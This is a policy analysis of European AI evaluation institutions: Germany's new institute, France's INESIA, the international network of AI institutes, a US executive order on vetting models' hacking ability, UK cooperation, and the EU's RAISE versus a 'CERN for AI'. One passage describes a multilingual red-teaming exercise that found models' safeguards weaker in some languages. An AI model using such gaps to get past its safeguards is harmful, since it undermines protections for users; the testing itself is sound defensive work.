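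No developer has publicly refused the German institute for this reason. The Commission would also have to agree to act, and companies that sign the Code of Practice already send the AI Office a safety report before release. The additional risk for them comes mostly from sharing early test results and internal models, but the institute needs to see these most. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the lobbying register, records the company's support for a German institute. That is encouraging, although a company risks much less by supporting an institute than by giving it an unreleased model.

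As a safeguard, Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA, without details about particular developers. This will be hard while the institute relies on the two authorities' own staff. A separate company (a GmbH) with its own employees and computers could do this much more easily, which may be a better reason to set one up than higher pay.

But if the institute shares too little, nobody will act on what it finds. Wählisch wants Germany to settle which authority can demand corrections after a serious finding, and when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must be involved. Developers would also benefit from knowing those rules before they hand over a model.

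### France and the other member states

France founded its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in early 2025. It is not a separate legal entity but a partnership of four existing organisations:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
- LNE, the measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government service that gives regulators technical help

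The partners have their own staff and budgets, which made INESIA cheap to start. But INESIA has no legal personality, so one of the partners has to act for it when it wants to hire a leading researcher on special terms or sign an access agreement. LNE also works for the AI Office as part of the Capgemini consortium, so some of the same people already work on both national and EU testing.

In June 2026 Bitkom listed nine countries with an AI safety or security institute, and France was the only EU member among them. Spain has an AI agency, AESIA, but it is a supervisory authority that enforces the AI Act. With Germany's institute, two of the 27 member states now have a body like Britain's, though neither is yet close to it in size.

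### What a national institute can do better

National governments are responsible for their own security, and the AI Act does not cover all of their concerns. Pralle and colleagues note that the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and its potential to spread widely, not by how exposed a single country is. A model that was unusually good at attacking software used only by German town halls would be an urgent problem for the German government, but the risk might not meet the Act's definition.

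A national institute can also work more closely with its country's intelligence services. If German spies learned that a foreign group was trying to use AI against hospitals, cleared staff at the institute could test whether current models would help with such an attack. The government would probably share less of that information with a body whose board included 26 other states. Grimm also sees a role for national institutes in arranging secure access to American models for their countries' armed forces and security agencies. He suggests running the models on isolated computers inside each country. An EU body would have little authority to arrange this.

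Germany's experience only partly supports the argument that national governments can move faster than the EU. Its institute had a working core about two months after the Council's decision, well ahead of the Commission's evaluation capacity. But Germany relied on existing staff, and the decision came two years after it had promised at the Seoul AI summit to support such institutes. Germany has yet to show that a national government can build a strong testing team as quickly as it can open an institute.

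### What a European body can do better

Most member states will never build an institute on the German scale. An annual budget of €75 million is about €0.90 per resident in Germany but about €55 in Estonia, whose hospitals and power grid are exposed to the same AI models as Germany's. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany has its own capacity, it depends on what foreign partners are willing to share; small countries would be in that position permanently.

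National institutes would find it harder to recruit experts than to secure money. Five institutes with 100 technical staff each would need 500 specialists, more than ten times the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Bitkom says Germany must begin by recruiting a technical director with a top international reputation. Few such people exist, and five countries would compete for them.

Developers would also need a separate arrangement with each institute, including an access agreement, a secure place to run the model and someone at the company to answer questions. Anthropic took months to agree on terms with ENISA alone. Each additional copy of a model with reduced safeguards would increase the risk of a leak. A developer that received requests from five institutes as well as the AI Office, ENISA and the evaluation capacity might help only the one or two it trusted most.

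A single country also has less bargaining power than the EU. Even Germany, the EU's largest economy, did not get access to Mythos at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Its government is not an especially important customer either. By Grimm's figures from June, $3 billion a year from three large European governments would equal 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue, or 2% for each government. The Commission can use the weight of the whole EU market and the AI Act's compulsory powers.

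### What duplication would cost

The table below compares the cost of five national institutes, each with the proposed German budget, with the cost of one pooled body. It assumes the pooled body would need twice the German budget to serve 27 governments. The last row adds a small team in every member state, at €5 million each, to advise ministers and handle classified information.

| Arrangement | Cost per year | Member states with direct access to testers |
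|---|---|---|
| Five national institutes | €375 million | 5 |
| One pooled body | €150 million | 27 |
| One pooled body and 27 national teams | €285 million | 27 |

Pooling would save €225 million a year if the national teams were dropped and €90 million if they were kept. The comparison probably overstates the cost of national institutes, because salaries are lower in some countries and others could follow France in using existing organisations. It also leaves out the benefits of duplication. Two teams that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, and if a developer refuses access to one, the other may still get it.

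Even the larger saving is small compared with the damage a major cyberattack could do, so cost alone is a poor reason to choose either national institutes or a European one. The stronger argument for a European institute is that the five national institutes would need far more specialists and would still leave 22 countries without one.

### A network with divided specialities

Europe could leave advice and classified work to national bodies and divide the expensive testing among them. Germany might lead the testing for cyberattack risks, France the work on measurement methods, and a country with a strong public health laboratory the testing for biological risks. The EU evaluation capacity could maintain the common tests and serve states that have no institute. Germany's two agencies already exchange technical information with France and the AI Office, so the network could build on existing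 ties.

Its members would need to run their tests the same way. If the German institute allowed twice as many tokens per attempt as the French one, the two could reach different conclusions about the same model.

National institutes would also need joint agreements with developers. If Anthropic gave a model to the German institute alone, the contract might forbid Germany from showing the results to Estonia. A single agreement could name the institutes that may test a model and the governments that may read the findings. Those governments would need secure channels and staff with security clearances that the others recognise. Germany could then warn its partners that a model can break into a certain kind of network, while keeping secret which hostile group its intelligence services had been watching.

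Specialisation would make each country depend on the others' politics. Wählisch points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the national institute in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness. If the country in charge of biological testing elected a government that lost interest, the network could lose that expertise. Each important subject would need a second team in another country, which would reduce the savings from specialisation.

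Germany has not yet planned its institute's second phase, and the Commission has not yet set the rules for its call. Germany could pay for its own advisers and put part of the proposed €75 million into shared testing, while the Commission could let national institutes join the consortia that bid. Both steps would be harder to arrange once each institute had hired its own specialists and signed its own contracts with developers.

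## Cooperation with American, British and other AI institutes

A European testing body would have less to do if other governments shared their findings. The EU has belonged to an international network of AI institutes since 2024, and for some years it also discussed AI with the United States in a joint council. Officials designed both mainly to compare methods and standards. Neither entitled the EU to see another government's test results, and since June 2026 US policy has been to keep its benchmarks for AI hacking ability classified.

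### The international network of AI institutes

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Commission takes part through the AI Office. The membership had not changed by July 2026, so it did not yet include Germany, whose institute opened a few weeks after that.

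The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance on interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may test models together and share results from their own tests, but only "as appropriate". A member that finds something alarming in an unreleased model has no duty to tell the others.

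In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) point out in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The new name fits the network's work, which is to compare testing methods, not to rule on whether a model is safe.

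The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guide, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the UK institute. The guide explains to third-party evaluators how to choose a test, keep results comparable and elicit a model's full ability, and what to record. The next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

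Some members also published their own advice. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as ways around a model's safeguards. France's INESIA suggested that evaluators with few resources first work out which results would change someone's decision, then begin with light tests. INESIA's advice is sensible for most European countries.

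### What a joint test looks like

In November 2024, the network ran a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One lesson was that small differences in method can noticeably change a model's score, even when two teams believe they are running the same test.

Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in February 2025 to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The EU, France and the UK took part. The testers gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both an AI grader and human reviewers assessed the answers.

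The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on automatic grading could have missed some failures. English and French were the only official EU languages in the exercise. Testing in the other 22 would be an obvious contribution for a European body, since few institutes elsewhere have much reason to test models in languages such as Estonian.

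Both models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them without a developer's permission or a secure building, and no government could object. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the nine members that took part, which were all the members except the United States, can agree on a method. It provides little evidence on whether anyone would share an unreleased American model with them.

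### What became of the American channels

The EU and the United States founded the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 so that ministers and commissioners could discuss trade and new technology. In December 2022 it produced a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI. At its sixth meeting, in April 2024, the two sides agreed that the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute would start a dialogue to exchange scientific information. The council did not meet again before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration has dealt with the EU on technology mainly through trade negotiations, and the council appears to have lapsed.

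The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still works with developers on voluntary tests, but the department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office is probably the foreign regulator that American developers worry about most, which makes it an awkward partner for the centre.

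European leaders still want to work with the US on AI. On 17 June 2026, five days after the US export order that shut off Anthropic's newest models, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a G7 summit that Europe and the US "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

### The executive order of June 2026

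Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could dull America's technological edge, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary procedure:

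1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

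The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners then had it for a month, the public release would come about two months after the government first saw it.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August.

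The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSA director makes the main decision, and NIST, the centre's parent agency, is only consulted. So even if the AI Office and the American centre resumed a close dialogue, the centre might not be able to share the results that Europe most wants.

### Could Europe use the American results?

Europe would find it easiest to share in the software patches. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. European hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so many of the patches would protect them too. They would be better protected if ENISA heard about serious flaws early. Under the Action Plan, ENISA is already supposed to make the EU's vulnerability database work better with those of other countries.

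Test results would be harder to obtain. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but doesn't mention foreign governments. American intelligence agencies could warn individual European governments, or allies through NATO, but a warning that the AI Office could not quote would be of little use in a case against a developer. The Office could also ask the developer for the results under Article 91 of the AI Act, but the company might not be free to hand over a classified assessment.

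Even a complete American report could not replace a European evaluation, because the Commission needs its own before it can make a developer reduce a systemic risk. The executive order also deals only with cyber capabilities, so testing under it would not cover biological weapons or loss of control. European testers would have to repeat some of the American cyber work and do all the testing for the other risks themselves. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because the network's pilot showed how much a score can depend on the testing method.

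### Working with the UK institute

Britain is a more promising partner. In a March 2025 Oxford policy brief, Thurnherr and colleagues sorted the tasks common to the AI Office and the UK institute into four levels of engagement. The right level depends mainly on how sensitive the information is and how much each side would gain from working together.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the brief | Developments since |
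|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Both teams work on the same problem together | Joint tests of models already on the market | Both took part in a network exercise on AI agents in 2025 |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to fit the other's | Consistent ways to measure and report results | The network completed its best-practice guide in July 2026 |
| Communication | Each informs the other but expects no change in response | Sharing reports of AI incidents | The Commission backed international sharing of incident reports in September 2026, but Britain did not sign the statement |
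| Separation | Each works alone | Pre-release tests involving sensitive security information | The White House interrupted the UK institute's early access in autumn 2026 |

Most of the progress has come through the network, where eight other members also have a say. The brief suggested that the two bodies start with a memorandum of understanding. In the Action Plan's section on international partners, the European Commission mentions the UK institute only as the network's coordinator.

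A British agreement with Canada shows what a direct arrangement could contain. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The AI Office could agree to all of that. But Britain and Canada will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand that has no EU members.

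In return, the EU could offer incident reports, which developers of the riskiest models must send to the AI Office but not to the UK institute. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement, but it's unclear whether the UK institute would qualify, because it isn't a regulator. The Commission could still share general findings, or ask companies for consent to share their reports.

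### The EU's offer to its partners

In the Action Plan's section on like-minded partners, the Commission lists many channels for cooperation but makes few commitments. It wants the G7 to cooperate on standards and model evaluation, and plans to raise evaluation in its digital partnerships with individual countries. It calls the network an important platform for common methods. It will also encourage structured talks between governments and leading developers, and strengthen its exchanges with NATO. Unlike the plan's three main parts, this section has no list of key actions, so none of these proposals has a deadline.

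Von der Leyen made the offer more prominent in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. She said the EU wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security" and other matters with Canada, the UK and similar partners, according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). The European Commission's summary of her initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), describes this as continuing existing work. She did not announce a particular test or a new institution to carry it out.

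Von der Leyen also promised to bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had introduced that phrase four days earlier in an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly and accept outside evaluators on their premises. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. The talks could be uncomfortable, because the AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

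Reactions to the speech were mixed. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that it repeated a company's rhetoric almost word for word. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the Oxford brief, thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Von der Leyen had also said that Europe could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface replied that Europe would still need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. Her point also applies to testing, since a partner without much expertise can contribute little to a joint evaluation.

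On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement in which the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory tests before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, the UK, France and Japan among the countries that did not sign. All four belong to the network, so its members can agree on how to test a model even if they disagree on whether tests should be compulsory.

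### One technical counterpart or one more test

Supporters of a dedicated EU body can argue that it would be a better partner for foreign institutes than the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the UK institute handles companies' proprietary information, while the Office is a regulator. A British tester who finds a flaw in an unreleased model has to consider whether telling the Office could get the developer fined, and whether the developer would then still share its next model with Britain. An EU body with no power to fine would reduce this problem. It could also give Canada or Japan a single point of contact for technical questions.

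The argument is weaker for cooperation with the United States. The UK institute cannot fine anyone, yet the White House asked developers to withhold models from it eight days after von der Leyen named Britain as a partner. A new EU body would have had the same problem.

A new EU institute would not automatically become Europe's only counterpart to the American, British and other AI institutes. France already has its own seat in their international network, and Germany may want one. The network's members are AI safety institutes and offices with a government mandate, so the winner of the Commission's call for an evaluation capacity might not qualify unless the Commission formally appointed it to represent the EU.

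Developers could object that the body would add another test. A company releasing a powerful model might already deal with the US government, the UK institute and the external evaluator it engages under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office could still demand access afterwards. If the US government took its full 30 days and a European body then needed three weeks, the two tests would take 51 days. Running them at the same time would avoid the delay, but the US government wants to go first.

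The objection is much weaker if the European test replaces one that the developer needs anyway. For example, the planned evaluation capacity could carry out the external testing under the Code, and the AI Office could commit to reading the resulting report before ordering tests of its own. The Oxford brief also suggests that the EU and Britain recognise each other's results, which would spare developers some repeated testing.

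A separate body would therefore help most with Britain, Canada and other partners that already want to cooperate but hold information they would hesitate to give a regulator. The planned evaluation capacity could offer much of the same benefit without becoming an agency, provided the Commission lets it sign agreements with foreign institutes and limits which of those institutes' confidential findings it must pass to the AI Office.

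## CERN as a model, and RAISE, the distributed institute the EU chose

Supporters of a European AI laboratory compare it with CERN because European states have jointly funded CERN for decades without any one of them taking it over. So far, the EU has invoked CERN's name more than it has copied its structure. In November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that coordinates grants, data and computing time for existing laboratories. It has no research site of its own and no guaranteed money from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

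### How CERN works

Twelve states founded CERN by treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN is therefore not an EU body, and the Commission has no vote in it. Twenty of CERN's 25 member states belong to the EU. The other five (Israel, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) together pay 24% of the members' contributions.

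Each member sends up to two delegates to the governing council, one scientific and one political, according to Hoos and Irgens, the two researchers who want a CERN for AI. The council approves the research programmes and appoints the director-general. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

Contributions depend on each country's average net national income over three years. For 2026 the members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly €1.3 billion), according to CERN. Germany pays 252 million francs (about €3.20 per resident) and Estonia 2 million (about €1.60 per resident).

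Every CERN member has one vote, however much it pays. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes, so in theory the 17 smallest contributors, which pay less than a quarter of the total, could pass a budget over the opposition of the eight largest. The treaty reduces this risk by letting states choose which programmes to join. They pay only for the ones they join and normally vote only on those. An AI laboratory could use the same rule to let some governments pay for an expensive model without requiring the rest to contribute.

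CERN is based in Geneva, where its members share particle accelerators. Its founding treaty requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and bars it from work for military purposes.

Setting up CERN took almost five years. Seifert traces the idea to a speech that the French physicist Louis de Broglie gave in December 1949. Governments that began in January 2027 and took as long would have a treaty in force in the autumn of 2031. They could start planning before the treaty was final, as CERN's founders did by setting up a provisional council in 1952.

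### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Physicists come to CERN because it has machines that no single European country would pay for. AI researchers, however, can rent chips from many companies and use them from anywhere. The chips also age quickly. Replacing the €5.9 billion of computing infrastructure in a large AI gigafactory every five years would cost about €1.2 billion a year, nearly as much as CERN's members contribute in total each year.

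Supporters can answer that CERN has also outgrown its machines, while the organisation that planned and paid for them has lasted. The 1971 version of its treaty lists two early accelerators, a set of storage rings that extended one of them, and a far more powerful accelerator still to come. Supporters also care more about bringing people together than about keeping hardware in one place. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a €35 billion plan for a laboratory, proposes a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing sites.

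This is a good reply, but if the computers can be elsewhere, the case for a single-site laboratory then depends on whether researchers do better work in the same place. A government would also have to accept paying for hardware indefinitely.

The second difference is competition. CERN's founders were trying to keep up with American and Soviet state laboratories, and no company was selling the discoveries they hoped to make. A public AI laboratory would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies can also release a better model in less time than the laboratory's council might need to agree on a budget.

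One answer is to do research that companies neglect. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* suggests studying how to make general-purpose models reliable, and estimates that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety. The share depends on what counts as safety research. The Commission has considered another niche, AI tools for scientists. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said science was probably one of the best uses of AI and doubted that using it to plan her dinner was worth the energy, Science|Business reported in *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024).

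Both answers work for a laboratory that can succeed without having the best model. They are much weaker for one meant to end Europe's dependence on American developers, because European companies will still buy the better product.

Secrecy is the hardest difference to overcome. A laboratory that trained a model with hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos could not safely publish the model, but a treaty like CERN's would require the laboratory to make its results available. CERN's treaty lets member states withhold their own information for security reasons, but this exception does not cover the laboratory's discoveries.

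A concentrated laboratory would probably be easier to secure than a scattered one, as the Centre for Future Generations argues. But it would give up CERN's openness, and governments would have to agree on who could see the results. CERN's associate members include India, Pakistan and Türkiye, and a European AI laboratory would probably have to be more selective. A laboratory that mainly built tools for astronomers or materials scientists, however, could publish nearly everything.

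### From a network's appeal to a president's promise

European researchers began campaigning for an AI version of CERN in 2018. More than 550 experts signed the founding document of CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, according to the encyclopedia entry *Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe*. Its founders were Hoos, Irgens and the computer scientist Philipp Slusallek. They wanted a network of research centres across Europe and a central facility similar to CERN. After a trademark dispute, the confederation changed its name to CAIRNE, which its members pronounce "kern".

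In February 2020 the Commission seemed to agree. A white paper called for a "lighthouse centre" that would attract the best researchers, because no European centre was big enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) describes the hub CLAIRE had in mind, which would have room for up to 800 researchers but employ no permanent academics. Leading scientists would keep their jobs at home and receive large grants to spend part of their time at the hub.

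ELLIS, another association of European AI researchers, preferred a network with sites in several countries, like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), over a central hub. Its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, argued that the label "AI" covered too many needs for one organisation to meet. Governments might also fear that a central hub would undercut their national AI strategies.

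The Commission has spent more than €100 million on nine "networks of excellence" that connect leading AI laboratories, instead of building the centre.

The proposal reappeared in April 2024 with a narrower purpose. At Vestager's request, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors had studied how AI could help researchers. It recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give public researchers computing power, cloud services and training. A separate European AI in Science Council would support the use of AI in every discipline. The group wanted the institute to counter the dominance of a few corporations over AI infrastructure (Scientific Advice Mechanism, 2024).

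The advisers did not estimate a cost. CLAIRE and euRobotics, a robotics association, were then asking for €100 billion over six years, a yearly average more than twelve times what CERN's members pay per year. A Commission source told Science|Business that the most plausible path was a pilot within Horizon Europe that could grow from 2028. The Commission later followed that path with RAISE.

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (quoted in Reddel and Pataki, 2024, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*). The promise combined two kinds of institution, because a research council usually gives grants to scientists who work elsewhere, while CERN runs its own laboratory. It therefore appealed to supporters of both. The advisers'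 chair, Nicole Grobert, said it was great to see their proposal gaining traction, according to European Interest, and supporters of a central laboratory welcomed the reference to CERN.

### What RAISE is

The Commission chose a network. It set out the plan for RAISE in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) and launched a pilot in Copenhagen a month later.

RAISE has two strands. "Science for AI" is research on AI itself, including models more capable and reliable than today's. Its European Network of Frontier AI Labs is meant to advance the technology. "AI in science" helps researchers in other fields use AI. Its "thematic networks of excellence" will each bring together laboratories from one scientific field.

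The first such field is materials science. In the Commission's example, laboratories would share materials data, train models on that data and connect the models to automated equipment that makes and tests new compounds for uses such as batteries or solar cells. The laboratories would stay where they are, and RAISE would give them common data standards, a joint research plan and access to public computers.

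Almost a year after launching RAISE, the Commission was still working out how to run it. The Commission wants both kinds of scientists, the member states and companies to have a say, with a small secretariat to coordinate the parts. It also plans a board of academics to advise on research priorities and, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*, on governance structures. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) gives 4 September 2026 as the deadline for applications.

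The money comes in separate parts, and the largest is for computing time:

| Amount | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €107 million | The pilot, including €75 million for research networks and doctoral training | First call published |
| €3 million | Coordination of AI in science | Project under way |
| Up to €600 million | Time on AI gigafactories for scientists and startups | No gigafactory chosen yet |
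| Not set | RAISE from 2028 | Waiting for the next EU budget |

The first three figures come from the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025). Spread over the two years of the pilot's calls, €107 million is about €54 million a year, which is around 4% of what CERN's members pay each year and less than the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

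### What RAISE had funded by late 2026

The coordination work started first, in January 2026, with SCIANCE, which appears to be the €3 million project. It has 13 partners, including EMBL and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and covers five fields, from fundamental physics to the humanities. According to OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026), the project will write a research agenda, plan infrastructure upgrades and try out the RAISE secretariat.

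The first research call offered €27.8 million and is dated 21 April 2026, according to Welcomeurope's *HORIZON EUROPE*. The call includes the materials science network, which the Government of Slovenia's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* describes as a pilot for how laboratories could cooperate as a virtual institute. Horizon Europe allows up to eight months for signing grants, so the network might not start work until around the end of the year, even if bids closed in April.

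In October the Commission also began collecting contributions from companies and foundations. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the drug company Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge contributions, which can be computing time, software licences, access to models or money. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) also reports a partnership between Mistral and CERN to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics. A foundation model learns from large amounts of data and can then serve many purposes. This project looks closer to the ambitious research that supporters of a CERN for AI want than anything else connected with RAISE so far, and it came from an existing laboratory and a company.

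The computing time will take longer, and researchers may have to wait until the second half of 2028 under EuroHPC's schedule for the gigafactories. That schedule could slip, since *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the gigafactory plan as stalling in mid-November. Until the gigafactories are available, RAISE projects can use the smaller AI factories, where EuroHPC gives selected EU-funded research priority without a second scientific review.

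RAISE's future after 2027 depends on the next EU budget. The Commission wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion and to develop RAISE further between 2028 and 2034. In June 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for the next research programme, but the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) leaves every amount open until governments settle the overall budget. Scientists deciding whether to leave a permanent job for a RAISE project therefore cannot know whether RAISE will have money in three years.

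### Did the EU relabel a network as a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens accuse von der Leyen and the Commission of "playing with words". In February 2025, von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission then used similar language for the gigafactories and its science programme. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a news item on EURAXESS, the EU's job portal for researchers, called RAISE a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'".

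CAIRNE has identified six attributes behind CERN's success, which make it possible to check the charge:

| What made CERN succeed, according to CAIRNE | RAISE |
|---|---|
| A treaty between states | A Commission strategy and research grants |
| Only public money, and independence from industry, single states and bodies such as the Commission | The Commission leads it, and companies contribute |
| A governing council with a scientific and a political delegate from each state | A role for scientists, states and companies, in a form still to be decided |
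| Large and stable long-term funding | A pilot, with no amount set from 2028 |
| One physical centre | None |
| Scientists who come for a time and take their knowledge home | Fellowships, doctoral networks and exchanges |

RAISE clearly has only the last of these, though it may come to have part of the third. When the advisers proposed EDIRAS in 2024, Hoos warned that a distributed institute could easily become a "relatively cost-neutral rebranding of rather ineffective existing initiatives". Grobert answered that it would include existing facilities but also involve heavy investment in new ones. So far the evidence supports Hoos's warning, because the EU was funding networks of AI laboratories before RAISE, and most of the new computing power will come from gigafactories that the EU wanted to build anyway.

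The charge is fair about the name, but it does not show that the EU chose the wrong design, since its own scientific advisers had openly recommended a distributed institute. CAIRNE also drew up its list to describe CERN, so a different kind of institute was bound to score badly on it.

### The case for a network

Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, defend the distributed model on behalf of the science advisers. They found no consensus among scientists on whether the institute should have a single site, but argue that AI can transform research in every discipline only if every university has access to it. A prestigious centre could also draw the best people away from universities and companies, and governments would then need other policies to compensate.

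Fairness between countries matters to the advisers too. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* quotes Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, who co-chaired the evidence review for the advice, as calling for "fair access to state-of-the-art AI facilities" for universities across Europe. A hub in Munich or Paris would bring little to a biologist in Sofia unless she could use its computers remotely. If she can, the hub's location matters less to her, so fairness is mainly an argument for open access.

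A more practical reason for a distributed institute is that Europe already has centres it can expand. Kimmo Koski runs the Finnish computing centre CSC and coordinates the consortium behind LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. He told Science|Business that expanding what Europe has would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch, and that most CERN scientists live elsewhere in the world anyway. Grobert thought that working from home had made a single physical institute outdated.

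The advisers also point to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. A review panel called its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community. The panel recommended a more diverse board, so the example is more a warning about who governs a central institute than about having one. CERN avoids this problem by giving every member state a seat on its council.

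The deciding reason for a distributed institute may have been political. A Commission source told Science|Business that member states would struggle to agree on one location because AI is so sensitive. Germany's quarrel over where to put its own security institute suggests the source was right.

### The case for a single centre

Supporters of a central laboratory have gained some well-known allies. The physicists Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Pierluigi Contucci invited scientists to Bologna, where they presented a manifesto for a European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence. Tremolada's *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the mathematician Cédric Villani among the signatories. Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-founder of ELLIS, also signed, so ELLIS's researchers and CLAIRE's were never completely divided.

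The manifesto proposes a compact public institution with a strong scientific core, working on both theory and applications, that would be independent but open to cooperation with companies. This is a much smaller undertaking than a laboratory that competes with OpenAI. It also avoids some of the problems with the CERN comparison, because a centre that relied mainly on people and theory would need fewer chips and could publish most of its work. Tremolada asks who would pay for it, and the manifesto's supporters have not yet found a government that will.

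The strongest evidence for concentration comes from the AI industry. The Centre for Future Generations argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by combining enormous computing power with excellent researchers working closely together. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

But these companies have offices in several cities. Their researchers share an employer, a research plan and a pool of chips that managers can assign to one project. Researchers in a network of grants share none of these. If ten RAISE laboratories each received a tenth of the available computing time, they could run many useful experiments, but none could train a model that needed all of it, and no one would have the authority to give one laboratory the others' shares. For training large models, it is therefore probably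 more important to have a single management than to put everyone in the same building.

EMBL shows that an institute spread across several sites can still have its own staff and budget. It has sites in six cities, but it is a treaty organisation funded by its member states. When ELLIS cited EMBL as a model in 2020, ELLIS was asking for more than a series of grants. The EU gave RAISE a distributed structure like EMBL's but no treaty or independent budget, and the lack of these may matter more than the lack of a single site.

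### Adding a centre to the network

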